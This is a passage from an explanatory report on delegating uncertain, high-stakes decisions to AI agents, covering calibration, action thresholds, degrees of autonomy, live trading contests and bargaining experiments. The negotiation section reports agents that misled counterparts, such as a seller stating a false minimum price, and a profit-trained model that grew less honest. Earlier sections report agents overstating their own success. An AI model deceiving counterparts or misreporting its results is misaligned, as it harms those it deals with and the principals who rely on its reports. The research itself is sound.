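# Delegating high-pressure decisions under imperfect information to AI agents

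## What makes a decision hard to hand to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. People and firms now use agents to trade, negotiate and defend computer networks. In each field, an agent acts for a principal, the person or firm whose money or systems are at risk, and it often has to choose before it has all the facts. For example, a trading agent must decide whether to hold or sell a share that was bought for $50 and has dropped to $44 on no visible news. A seller's agent must accept or refuse $20,000 for a machine that the owner hoped to sell for $21,000, without knowing how high the buyer would go. A security agent must decide what to do when a company's server starts sending data to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning. It can cut the server off from the network or keep watching.

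People find these decisions hard too. An agent has an extra difficulty, which comes from the way it gets its information.

### How an agent works

The software around the model, called the scaffold, links it to everything else. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, describe the scaffold as an interface that writes prompts for the model and converts the model's output into a form other systems can use. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) sets out the cycle for a coding agent made by OpenAI. Applied to the suspicious server, it runs like this:

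1. The scaffold joins its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the security alert into one text, the prompt.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a message or a request to use a tool, for example to fetch the last hour of logins on the server.
3. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model processes the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request in it.

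The agent isolates the server the same way it runs a search. The model writes a line of text requesting the tool, and the scaffold carries out the request. But once the server is isolated, customers can no longer reach it.

An agent's prompt grows with every turn, but a model can only process a limited amount of text at once, including its own output. This limit is called the context window, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Scaffolds deal with this by compaction, which replaces the long record with a shorter one. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that models recall details less accurately as the window fills, and that cutting too much during compaction can lose a fact whose importance only becomes clear later.

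Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the information the scaffold provides. If the price feed is ten minutes behind, the model uses an outdated price. If the log tool returns only the first hundred lines and the intruder's login is on line 140, the login can't affect the decision. An agent can also lack facts that its principal has on file because nobody gave it access to the file.

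### Imperfect information in a hand of poker

Under imperfect information, a decision-maker cannot see everything that bears on the outcome, and even a perfect scaffold could not supply all of it. Poker is the usual example because each player holds private cards, whereas both players in chess see the whole board. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says Google DeepMind and Kaggle added poker to their public contests between models because of this difference, which forces a poker player to infer the opponent's hand and quantify the uncertainty.

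At the last bet of a poker hand, the state, meaning the facts at that moment, includes both players' cards, the shared cards and the money in the pot. The agent can see all of it except the opponent's cards. It can only have a belief about those, which is a probability it assigns to something it cannot observe. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and the agent's hand beats every weak hand and loses to every strong one. From earlier play, the agent estimates that this opponent bets with 90% of strong hands and bluffs with 60% of weak ones. Out of 100 such hands, the opponent would bet 45 strong ones and 30 weak ones. If the opponent bets, the agent's belief that it is ahead should therefore be 30 out of 75, or 40%.

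Suppose the estimate of the bluffing rate was wrong, and this opponent bluffs with only 16% of weak hands. The bets then come from 45 strong hands and 8 weak ones, so the agent's true chance of being ahead is about 15%. Neither the agent's arithmetic nor a single showdown would reveal the mistake, because the agent would win some of these hands and lose others at either bluffing rate.

The mistake shows up only over many hands, as poor calibration. A well-calibrated agent wins about 40% of the hands in which it puts its chances at 40%. Agents tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents review proposed solutions to 100 programming tasks and estimate the probability that each solution worked. Agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of the solutions worked. The figures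 were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Those models have since had successors, but *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) still found that agents overestimated their own results on average. Giving them more information reduced the error.

Poorly calibrated estimates can still be useful if they are higher for successes than for failures, because a firm can then send the lowest-rated cases to a person. The evidence is split on whether this ranking can be trusted. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports confidence scores that were consistently too high but good enough to rank cases. In the programming study, however, a working solution got a higher estimate than a failed one only 51% to 58% of the time under ordinary review, where chance would give 50%. Averages can also hide large errors. In *Act or Escalate?*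 (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but only because large overestimates on some tasks cancelled out large underestimates on others.

### The action threshold

How much a bad estimate costs depends on what the agent does with it. Let p be the probability that acting is right. Acting rightly gains G, acting wrongly loses L, and waiting gives zero. On average, acting is then worth

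p × G − (1 − p) × L

which is more than zero when

p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of being right above which acting beats not acting. In the poker hand, suppose the opponent's bet brought the pot to $300 and a call costs $100. The threshold is 100 / (300 + 100), or 25%. For the server, suppose isolating it saves $90,000 if there is an intruder and costs $10,000 in lost business if there is none. The threshold is 10,000 / 100,000, or 10%. If the true probability of an intruder is 15%, a security agent that isolates the server in 100 such cases will, on average, cut off a healthy machine in 85 of them and still leave its principal $500,000 better off.

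"Waiting" means whatever the agent would otherwise do. For the seller's agent, that can be accepting the $20,000. If the agent refuses, the buyer might pay $21,000 or walk away, leaving the agent to sell to someone else at $16,000. Refusing either gains $1,000 or loses $4,000, so the agent should refuse only if it is more than 80% sure that the buyer will pay $21,000.

If the agent in the poker hand believes it has a 40% chance of winning, calling appears to be worth 0.40 × $300 − 0.60 × $100, an expected profit of $60. If its true chance is 15%, calling is worth 0.15 × $300 − 0.85 × $100, an expected loss of $40. The agent calls when it should fold, even though every step after the first estimate is correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. An agent that always overestimates its chances by 25 percentage points will therefore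 call with any hand when the threshold is 25%.

The same rule applies to escalation, or passing a decision to a person. If a wrong action costs four times as much as a person's time, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adds that the helper may be wrong too. If help costs $100 and an error costs $1,000, the agent should ask an infallible helper whenever its own chance of being right is below 90%. If the helper is right only 85% of the time, the threshold falls to 75%.

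Models do not reliably apply such rules by themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer exam questions or abstain, with one point for a right answer and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong one. Over that range, the confidence needed to justify answering rises from 9% to 99%, but the models kept answering almost everything. Scores improved when the researchers applied the formula to each model's stated confidence, which suggests that software outside the model should do this step where it can. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured thresholds by telling eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recording when they chose to escalate. GPT-5-mini switched from escalating to acting at about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. Neither the size nor the design of a model predicted its threshold.

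Both experiments used models, mostly small, that are now at least a generation old, and neither involved a long task with tools. Training can also help. One small model learned to make the right choice every time at several cost ratios, including on a kind of decision it had not trained on, but only when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, its score fell to about 84% because it used an invented one. Outside an experiment, the figure is often unavailable.

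### Four sources of pressure

Time pressure, high stakes, irreversible actions and an adversary all make a decision harder, but they change different terms in the calculation.

Waiting can reduce the gain from acting. While the agent studies the server, an intruder may be copying files. Once most of them have been copied, isolating the server might save $30,000 instead of $90,000, which raises the threshold for isolating it from 10% to 25%. Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence is likely to change the decision and to arrive before the gain is gone. An agent's speed helps here, but it also lets errors accumulate before anyone notices. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), named the pace at which agents can act as the main source of new risk.

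Larger stakes don't change the threshold if gains and losses grow in proportion. If every sum in the poker hand were a thousand times larger, the threshold would still be 25%, though the same false belief would cost $40,000 a call. The threshold rises when losses grow faster than gains. A fund that a single loss would close has to count the closure as part of L, so it needs far better odds than a fund that could absorb the loss.

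L also depends on whether, and how quickly, someone can reverse the action. Suppose the $10,000 for wrongly isolating the server represents two hours of lost business before a technician reconnects it. If reconnecting took two days, the same mistake would cost $240,000 and the threshold would rise from 10% to 73%. A completed payment or a signed contract is often closer to the two-day case.

An adversary can manipulate what an agent believes. Market prices and hardware faults can also mislead an agent, but a bluffing opponent or an intruder who deletes log entries chooses what the agent sees. Kelly describes a second game in the same contests, Werewolf, in which some players lie about who they are and the others try to identify them, for instance by comparing each player's claims with their votes. Past frequencies are a weak guide against someone who adapts. An opponent who notices that the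 agent calls too often will stop bluffing, and the 60% that the agent learned from earlier hands will be out of date. In the hand above, if exactly a quarter of the opponent's bets are bluffs, calling and folding have the same expected value.

### Degrees of delegation

A principal can delegate only part of a decision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank, whose ten levels described the remote control of undersea equipment. A common scale for AI agents, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Four degrees of delegation are enough to distinguish the arrangements that matter in trading, negotiation and network defence.

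| The agent | Falling share | Offer for the machine | Suspicious server |
|---|---|---|---|
| advises | recommends a sale; the trader places the order | drafts a reply; the seller sends it | lists the evidence; an analyst isolates the server |
| acts after approval | prepares the order and sends it when the trader agrees | accepts once the seller agrees | isolates the server once an analyst agrees |
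| acts within limits | sells up to a fixed amount per day | accepts anything above a set price | isolates office laptops but not the payment system |
| acts freely | chooses what to trade and how much | sets its own terms | chooses any response |

A human is in the loop when they must approve an action before the agent takes it. In the last two rows, a person may instead be on the loop, watching and able to intervene. Approval takes time, so it fits badly with decisions that lose their value within minutes.

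Real systems mix these degrees. A joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, summarised in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), used similar categories, including one for agents that need approval only for certain actions. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, Mills (2026) expects firms to sort actions by risk, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger controls on actions that are valuable or matter to a customer.

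Feng and colleagues argue that how much autonomy an agent has is a design decision, separate from how capable it is. A designer can require a very good agent to ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a narrow task. They also separate autonomy from the range of tools an agent has, so the principal can adjust both what the agent can do and how much of it the agent does without a person.

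The principal also has to decide what enforces the degree of delegation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that whenever an agent calls a tool, it chooses to act instead of asking. If the agent is only instructed to ask when unsure, the model still makes that choice, and the result depends on its threshold for asking and its calibration. A scaffold can remove that choice by blocking the isolation tool until an analyst approves.

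## What have traders delegated to agents, and how have agents done in live markets?

Financial firms use agents widely, but few let them decide trades. The most detailed count is the joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which appeared in October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Banks, insurers, investment firms and others sent 196 responses, and 105 of these firms also answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT gives the answers of the 105:

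| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| support decisions that people make | 80% |
| act within set rules | 46% |
| act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can run several kinds of agent, so the shares overlap. The last one represents about two firms.

Agents that act within set rules rarely trade. The most common agents help with office productivity and coding, and 16% of the firms use agents to communicate with customers automatically. No more than 9% use agents, or plan to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. In *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. Such firms delegate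 the work around a trade instead. According to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), language models parse news for quantitative trading firms, draft memos at hedge funds and detect fraud at big banks. The pattern also holds outside Britain. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the most common use of AI was process automation, at 79% of firms.

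Other surveys suggest much more autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June report in which the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. Much of the gap may come from wording. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise caution about claims of adoption because the industry has no clear definition of an agent. A firm whose agent resets passwords under fixed rules could truthfully report "autonomy" in one survey and still fall into the second row of the British table. The British figures are limited too, since firms reported on themselves and only about a hundred answered in full. But the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which worries about many agents reacting to the same information, also still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's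 *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### Agents for retail investors

Individual investors can now delegate more than most banks do. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account, where the agents can use only the money the customer has put there. Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade and provides a button that disconnects the agent. At first the agents could trade only shares.

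That version suited people who already had an agent. In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app that can analyse the market, design a strategy and trade around the clock. Since May, more than 150,000 of Robinhood's nearly 30 million customers, or about 0.5%, had opened accounts for agents. According to 金融界's *Robinhood发布可离线自动交易的AI智能体，面向近3000万普通投资者* (2026), the customer names the agent, opens its account and picks one of three models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol or Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A planned feature called Loops would let the agent repeat an options strategy while the customer is offline.

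By default, the customer approves each order, but PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports that customers can turn this off. The agent can then trade freely within a separate account of limited size, which caps the loss from a bad decision but doesn't make bad decisions less likely. Robinhood warns in its disclosures for third-party agents that the agents can misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information, and that the customer carries all the risk. The US brokerage regulator FINRA also lists agents as a new area of risk, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

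### Contests with real money

Most of the public evidence on how well agents trade comes from contests in live markets. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 asks whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance and no special training. The company argues that fixed tests can't answer this, partly because their questions and answers end up in the models' training data.

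The first season ran for 17 days in October and November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency through perpetual futures, contracts that track a price and have no expiry date. A trader puts up only part of a contract's value, and the rules allowed positions worth up to 20 times the money put up. All six received the same instructions, prices and order-book data but no news, and no person could intervene.

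Four of the six models lost money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. A later review on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), gives the same balances for the two profitable models but different ones for the other four.

| Model | Final balance (ForkLog) | Return from that balance | Return in the 新浪网 review |
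|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% | −31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% | −57% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% | −45% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% | −63% |

The six accounts together lost 28% to 30% of their money on either set of figures. The contest had no comparison account that simply held bitcoin, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the models' choices and how much from the market's fall, which began around October 22.

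Nof1 then moved to tokens that track the share prices of US technology companies such as Tesla and Nvidia. Eight models traded for two weeks in four parallel contests, and each model started each contest with $10,000. One contest had no extra rules. Another imposed strict stop-losses, which are orders that close a position once it has lost a set amount. In the third, models could see their rivals' balances and rankings, and in the fourth, they could borrow as much as they liked.

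Only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit, and all 32 together lost about a third of their $320,000. Grok 4.20 performed best, with a 12% return across all four contests. It gained 35% in the contest with visible rankings and averaged less than 5% in the other three.

Nof1 has planned a second full season with web search, longer reasoning and more data, but it had not begun as of November 27, 2026, according to 新浪网. All of Alpha Arena's results therefore come from late-2025 models, at least a generation behind those Robinhood offers. In July 2026, HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) announced the results of another live test, Agentic Trader, in which leading models traded currencies on their own.

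Losses like Alpha Arena's are common. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 contests of this kind. ThinkAdvisor reports that every one had at least one profitable model, but that the median model made money in only two. Having at least one profitable model in every contest is weak evidence of skill. If eight models each had a 30% chance of ending in profit, and their results were independent, at least one would do so in 94% of contests. The median result is more informative because one lucky account can't move it.

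### Why the agents lost money

Azhang says that models are good at research and at finding the right tools, but not at judging how much each of the many influences on a share price matters. A prompt can include analyst ratings, insider transactions and shifts in sentiment, but the model still has to weigh them against a falling price. He says the agents mistimed trades, chose the wrong position sizes and traded too often.

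Overtrading is the easiest of these faults to measure. In the contest with visible rankings, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen, given identical instructions, made 1,418, or about 100 a day. The cost of each trade includes a fee, the gap between the buying and selling prices, and any price movement while the order goes through. If these total $2.50 per trade, or 0.05% of a $5,000 order, Grok's trades would cost $395 and Qwen's would cost $3,545, more than a third of a $10,000 account.

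Trading costs also raise the action threshold. Suppose each trade gains or loses $50 before costs. If trading were free, a trade would be worth making whenever the agent's chance of being right was above 50%. With a cost of $2.50 per trade, a right decision gains $47.50 and a wrong one loses $52.50, so the threshold rises to 52.5%. An overconfident agent that believes it is right 55% of the time, but is actually right 51% of the time, would still trade. It would average a $1 gain per trade if trading were free, but after costs it would lose an average of $1.50, or about $2,100 over 1,418 trades.

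In both Alpha Arena rounds, the top account traded relatively little. Qwen won the first season with 43 trades, while Gemini made 238 and lost about half its money. But two winners are too few to establish that trading less caused the profits. 新浪网 points out that Grok may have traded less because it could see its rivals' rankings or because of market conditions, and there is no way to tell which from the experiment.

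Position sizing can ruin an agent even when its predictions are good. An agent that starts with $10,000 and wins 55 of 100 even-money bets ends with about $16,500 if it stakes 10% of its account each time. With the same wins and losses, it ends with about $1.40 if it stakes half. At that size, each of the 45 losses halves the account, and recovering from one takes a 100% gain.

Borrowing has a similar effect. At the first season's leverage limit of 20 times, $10,000 controls a position of $200,000, and a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out the account. Qwen won with a small number of trades, usually at high leverage, and could have finished last if a few of them had gone the other way.

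Large positions also make timing matter more. The share from the first section was bought at $50 and is now at $44. Suppose an agent correctly judges that it will return to $50 and buys more. If the agent uses only its own money, it can wait. If it has borrowed to hold ten times its stake, a fall to $39.60 uses up the whole stake, and the exchange closes the position. The agent then earns nothing if the share later rises to $50. A language model's knowledge of a company may help it judge what a share is worth, but helps much less in predicting how the price will move in the meantime.

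### One instruction, several strategies

The models also behaved differently when given identical instructions. Azhang says that in the stock contests, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini readily bet on falling ones, and Qwen readily borrowed large amounts. Claude also rarely bet on falling prices in the first season. The shared instructions can't explain these differences, although they may have led all the models to take more or less risk.

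An agent's trading behavior in one market does not reliably carry over to another. Qwen made the fewest trades reported for the crypto season, but nine times as many as Grok in one of the stock contests. Nof1 also found that small changes in a prompt's wording could sharply alter how often a model traded, how much it risked and whether it tended to bet on rising or falling prices. Even with the same prompt, a model can make different decisions from one run to the next.

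The instruction "invest cautiously" leaves many decisions to the model, such as how much to hold in cash and whether to sell after a 10% fall. A Robinhood customer who switches models may therefore end up with a different strategy without realizing it. Customers can reduce this problem by setting numerical limits, but they then delegate fewer decisions to the agent.

Doug Clinton, who runs Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund driven by language models, told Bloomberg that results can improve when someone tells a model it is showing a bias. A person has to notice the bias first, which requires a record of many decisions.

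### How much can a short contest show?

Traders normally backtest a strategy, which means running it on past prices. Robinhood suggests that customers have an agent backtest a rule that buys shares after unusual falls and sells them when they recover, and then use the rule to trade. For a language model, backtests have a serious flaw called lookahead bias, where the test uses information that nobody had at the time. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on accounts of the pandemic crash and the recovery.

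Lookahead bias is an old problem in finance, but it is harder to remove from a language model, because a researcher can't delete what the model learned about later prices as easily as rows in a spreadsheet. Even a backtest of a fixed rule can be biased if the model chose the rule, since it may have done so using training data that showed the rule had worked. The tester can avoid this by using only prices from after the model's training data ends. For a new model, that leaves a few months at most, and often only the live market.

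Live markets bring a different problem because luck takes a long time to average out. The usual measure of a trader's skill is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns (a measure of how much they vary). A trader who beats the safe return by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

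Over a number of years, the uncertainty in the trader's average return shrinks in proportion to the square root of that number. Dividing the average by its uncertainty gives the t-statistic:

t = Sharpe ratio × √years

By convention, a t of 2 counts as reasonable evidence that a result is not luck. A trader with no skill at all would land that far from zero, in one direction or the other, about one time in 20. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, which most professionals would be glad to have, reaching t = 2 takes about four years. Shorter tests can only detect much better traders:

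| Length of test | Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks (Alpha Arena, stocks) | 10.2 |
| 17 days (Alpha Arena, crypto) | 9.3 |
| 6 weeks | 5.9 |
| 1 year | 2 |
| 4 years | 1 |

*Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* (Jiang, Li and colleagues) used Agentic Trader to find out which of the leading models trades best. A contest of a few weeks can't settle that unless one model is extraordinarily good. The formula for how long a test must run assumes that each period's return is independent of the last and that the trader's skill stays constant. Real markets have rare, large losses that a short test will usually miss, so the test often needs to be longer than the formula suggests.

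A firm that waited for a four-year record of an AI agent's trading would be judging a model that its developer had since replaced several times. If the firm upgraded along the way, the record would combine results from several models, whose trading habits might differ as much as Qwen's and Grok's did.

The losses call for the same caution. The 26 losing accounts in the stock contests all traded the same few stocks in the same two weeks, so they don't count as 26 independent pieces of evidence that agents can't trade. The agents' behaviour is better evidence than their returns. Qwen made 1,418 trades, and the cost of making them didn't depend on whether the market rose or fell. A firm can learn more from a two-week trial by looking at how often the agent trades, how much it borrows and what it does after a loss.

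### Would better data and scaffolds help?

Azhang thinks language models have no chance of making money from trading unless they have a sophisticated scaffold and a good supply of data. He has a commercial reason to say so, since Nof1 plans to sell a system that retail traders can use to build agents. But he also told Bloomberg that simply giving a model money and letting it trade is "not a thing yet", which would not help sell unattended trading.

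Moran points out that the agents in these contests lack the private research and fast order execution of a large fund, and he expects that the same agents would do better inside one. This is plausible, especially for the first season of Alpha Arena, which gave the models only market data and no news, even though reading and summarising text is one of their main strengths.

Results are better on narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts, earnings call transcripts, economic data and up to ten web searches, then asks them to predict the direction of earnings estimates. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT was right 68% of the time, the best result so far, and Clinton says scores tend to rise with each new release. The improvement is even clearer in general forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best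 forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in the summer of 2026, a gap so small that it could be due to chance.

An agent that correctly predicts strong earnings can still lose money buying the shares, though, because the price already reflects those earnings if other investors expect them too. Unlike a forecaster, a trader also pays for each trade, chooses how much to stake and risks running out of money before the event happens. Late-2026 models may well trade better than those in Alpha Arena, but we can't tell by how much from forecasting scores alone.

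Software can deal with some of the faults, for example by limiting the number of trades in a day or the size of a position. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents live in US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrency. According to a summary by Bighead's Algorithm Notes, a model's general intelligence did not guarantee profits, and agents with robust risk control were more stable across markets. Limits on trades and positions mainly stop an agent from wasting an advantage, and they only slow the losses of an agent that has none.

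Public contests may also miss profitable agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no trading bot he follows has shown a lasting advantage. He thinks one reason is that secretive firms keep practical trading techniques to themselves, so the techniques never reach the models' training data. He also expects anyone who builds a successful agent to keep quiet about it, because success in the market is worth more to them than extra followers online. This secrecy makes the lack of public successes weaker evidence that agents can't trade profitably, and it leaves outsiders unable to check a firm's claim that its private agent makes money.

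### Compared with human traders

Human traders often do poorly too. Most actively managed funds lag the broad market, and Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) notes that most people who actively trade individual stocks lose money or underperform. Bloomberg's article likens the median agent's failure to the record of human fund managers, but those managers are judged against the market, while Flat Circle looked at whether the median agent made any profit. A fund that returns 8% in a year when the market returns 10% has lagged the market but still made its investors money. The Alpha Arena stock accounts lost a third of their capital in two weeks, which would be a disaster for an ordinary share fund.

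A fair test would give people and agents the same money, market, borrowing limits and information over the same period. It would also include an account that buys an index fund and holds it. Nof1 plans to add a buy-and-hold account and simple rule-based strategies to later experiments. For a retail customer, the index fund is the most important comparison because it is cheap, requires no skill and beats most professionals.

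## How do agents fare when they negotiate with someone who knows things they do not?

A negotiated price has no public benchmark, unlike a trading agent's results, which anyone can compare with an index fund. Nobody publishes what a better negotiator would have got, and the other side has good reason to hide it.

Large companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone nevertheless use agents to bargain with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the vendor Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use similar products. Individuals can use such agents too. FishBargain, for example, haggles for sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

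How much these agents decide is hard to establish, because Liang and Xu's references for the procurement products are mostly vendors' websites. Such systems usually come with approval rules, cost databases and a step where a person signs off, so most of them probably act after approval or within limits. The experiments below leave out most of these controls, so they are better evidence of how models bargain than of how well a product with the controls performs.

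### The bargaining zone

Suppose the seller of a used car will accept as little as $8,000, a buyer will pay up to $10,000, and each hides their limit from the other. These limits are their reservation prices, and the range between them is the bargaining zone. A deal anywhere in the zone creates $2,000 of gain, and the price determines how they split it. At $9,200, the seller gains $1,200 and the buyer $800. If the buyer would pay no more than $7,500, there would be no zone, and the right outcome would be no deal.

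A reservation price depends on the next best option, not on what the principal hopes for. The owner of the machine in the first section wanted $21,000 but could get only $16,000 elsewhere, so the reservation price was $16,000. An agent needs this figure to know when to walk away. But if a buyer's agent reveals the buyer's reservation price, the seller can ask for almost that much.

Hiding the figures can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose the car's seller thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $10,000 or $8,500, and can name only one price. Asking $8,400 always produces a sale and gains $400. Asking $9,900 produces a sale half the time and gains $1,900 when it does, or $950 on average. The seller therefore does better by asking $9,900, even though a buyer with an $8,500 limit will refuse.

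In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no set of bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade when each side privately knows its own reservation price and neither can be sure that a bargaining zone exists. The theorem assumes that both sides take part voluntarily and pursue their own interests, and that no outsider adds money. A fixed price of $9,000, for example, would prevent a sale between a seller who needs $9,200 and a buyer who would pay $9,800. If the price instead depends on the limits the two sides state, both have a reason to misstate them.

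Some deals will therefore fail however good the negotiators are. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as background to its finding that even the strongest agents missed some of the gains from trade.

### Does it help to know the other side's limit?

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found the opposite of what standard bargaining theory predicts. Under that theory, an agent that knows the other side's limit and hides its own will take most of the gain.

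The agents haggled over ten cheap goods such as rice and soap. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's lower limit was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's upper limit was between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. In some trials both agents knew both limits, in others only the buyer or only the seller did, and in the rest neither did. An agent that didn't know the other's limit knew only the range it fell in. Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself 80 times in each condition.

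The agents reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two ranges never overlapped and a price of $2.10 for the rice would always have suited both sides. When only one agent knew both limits, the other took most of the gain:

| Model | Share taken by an uninformed buyer | Share taken by an uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
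| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The informed agents tried to mislead the other side. GPT-5.2, which judged the negotiations and could see both limits, rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), with 1 for misleading but technically true statements and 2 for withholding information without lying. The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In one trial where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one. The number of outright lies is uncertain because GPT-5.2 rarely gave a 0, while a second judge, GLM 5.2, did so more often.

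The uninformed agents were somewhat credulous, averaging between 2.3 and 2.7 on a scale where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them.

Uninformed agents still came out ahead because of the prices they offered. Suppose a rice seller will accept no less than $1.80. A buyer that knows this has little reason to offer $1.40, but one that knows only the range the limit falls in might try it. Informed sellers tended to respond by lowering their price. Uninformed agents made opening offers beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of trials, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew everything. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages, leaving only prices, GPT-5.2's uninformed buyers lost about half their advantage, while its uninformed sellers kept most of theirs.

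Ignorance may not be an advantage in general, because a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, didn't show the effect, and each model played only against itself. Agents can also learn to bargain harder. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit, with no reward for deception, it got better prices but became less honest. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers lost money by agreeing. When the same trained model played both sides, it closed fewer deals than before training.

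Newer models sometimes use information aggressively without such training. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (*Who Should Know What?*, 2026) ran small auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. When agents knew only how the others ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 achieved 97%. When they knew everyone's exact limits, the figures fell to 64% and 62%. Sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and trades that would have benefited both sides fell through.

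Making the first offer could matter as much as knowing the other side's limit. In one-to-one bargaining with six messages and both limits known, Grok 4.7's sellers took 99% of the gain when they made the first offer and 17% when the buyer did. An agent that alone knew both limits could still end up with less than its uninformed opponent if it moved second. A firm therefore can't assume that research on a supplier's costs will get its agent a better price, and it needs to test the agent under the bargaining rules the agent will face.

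### Broken budgets and unnecessary generosity

An agent can also lose money by ignoring a limit it knows. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, for up to 30 rounds. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Both had instructions to reject any deal outside their limits.

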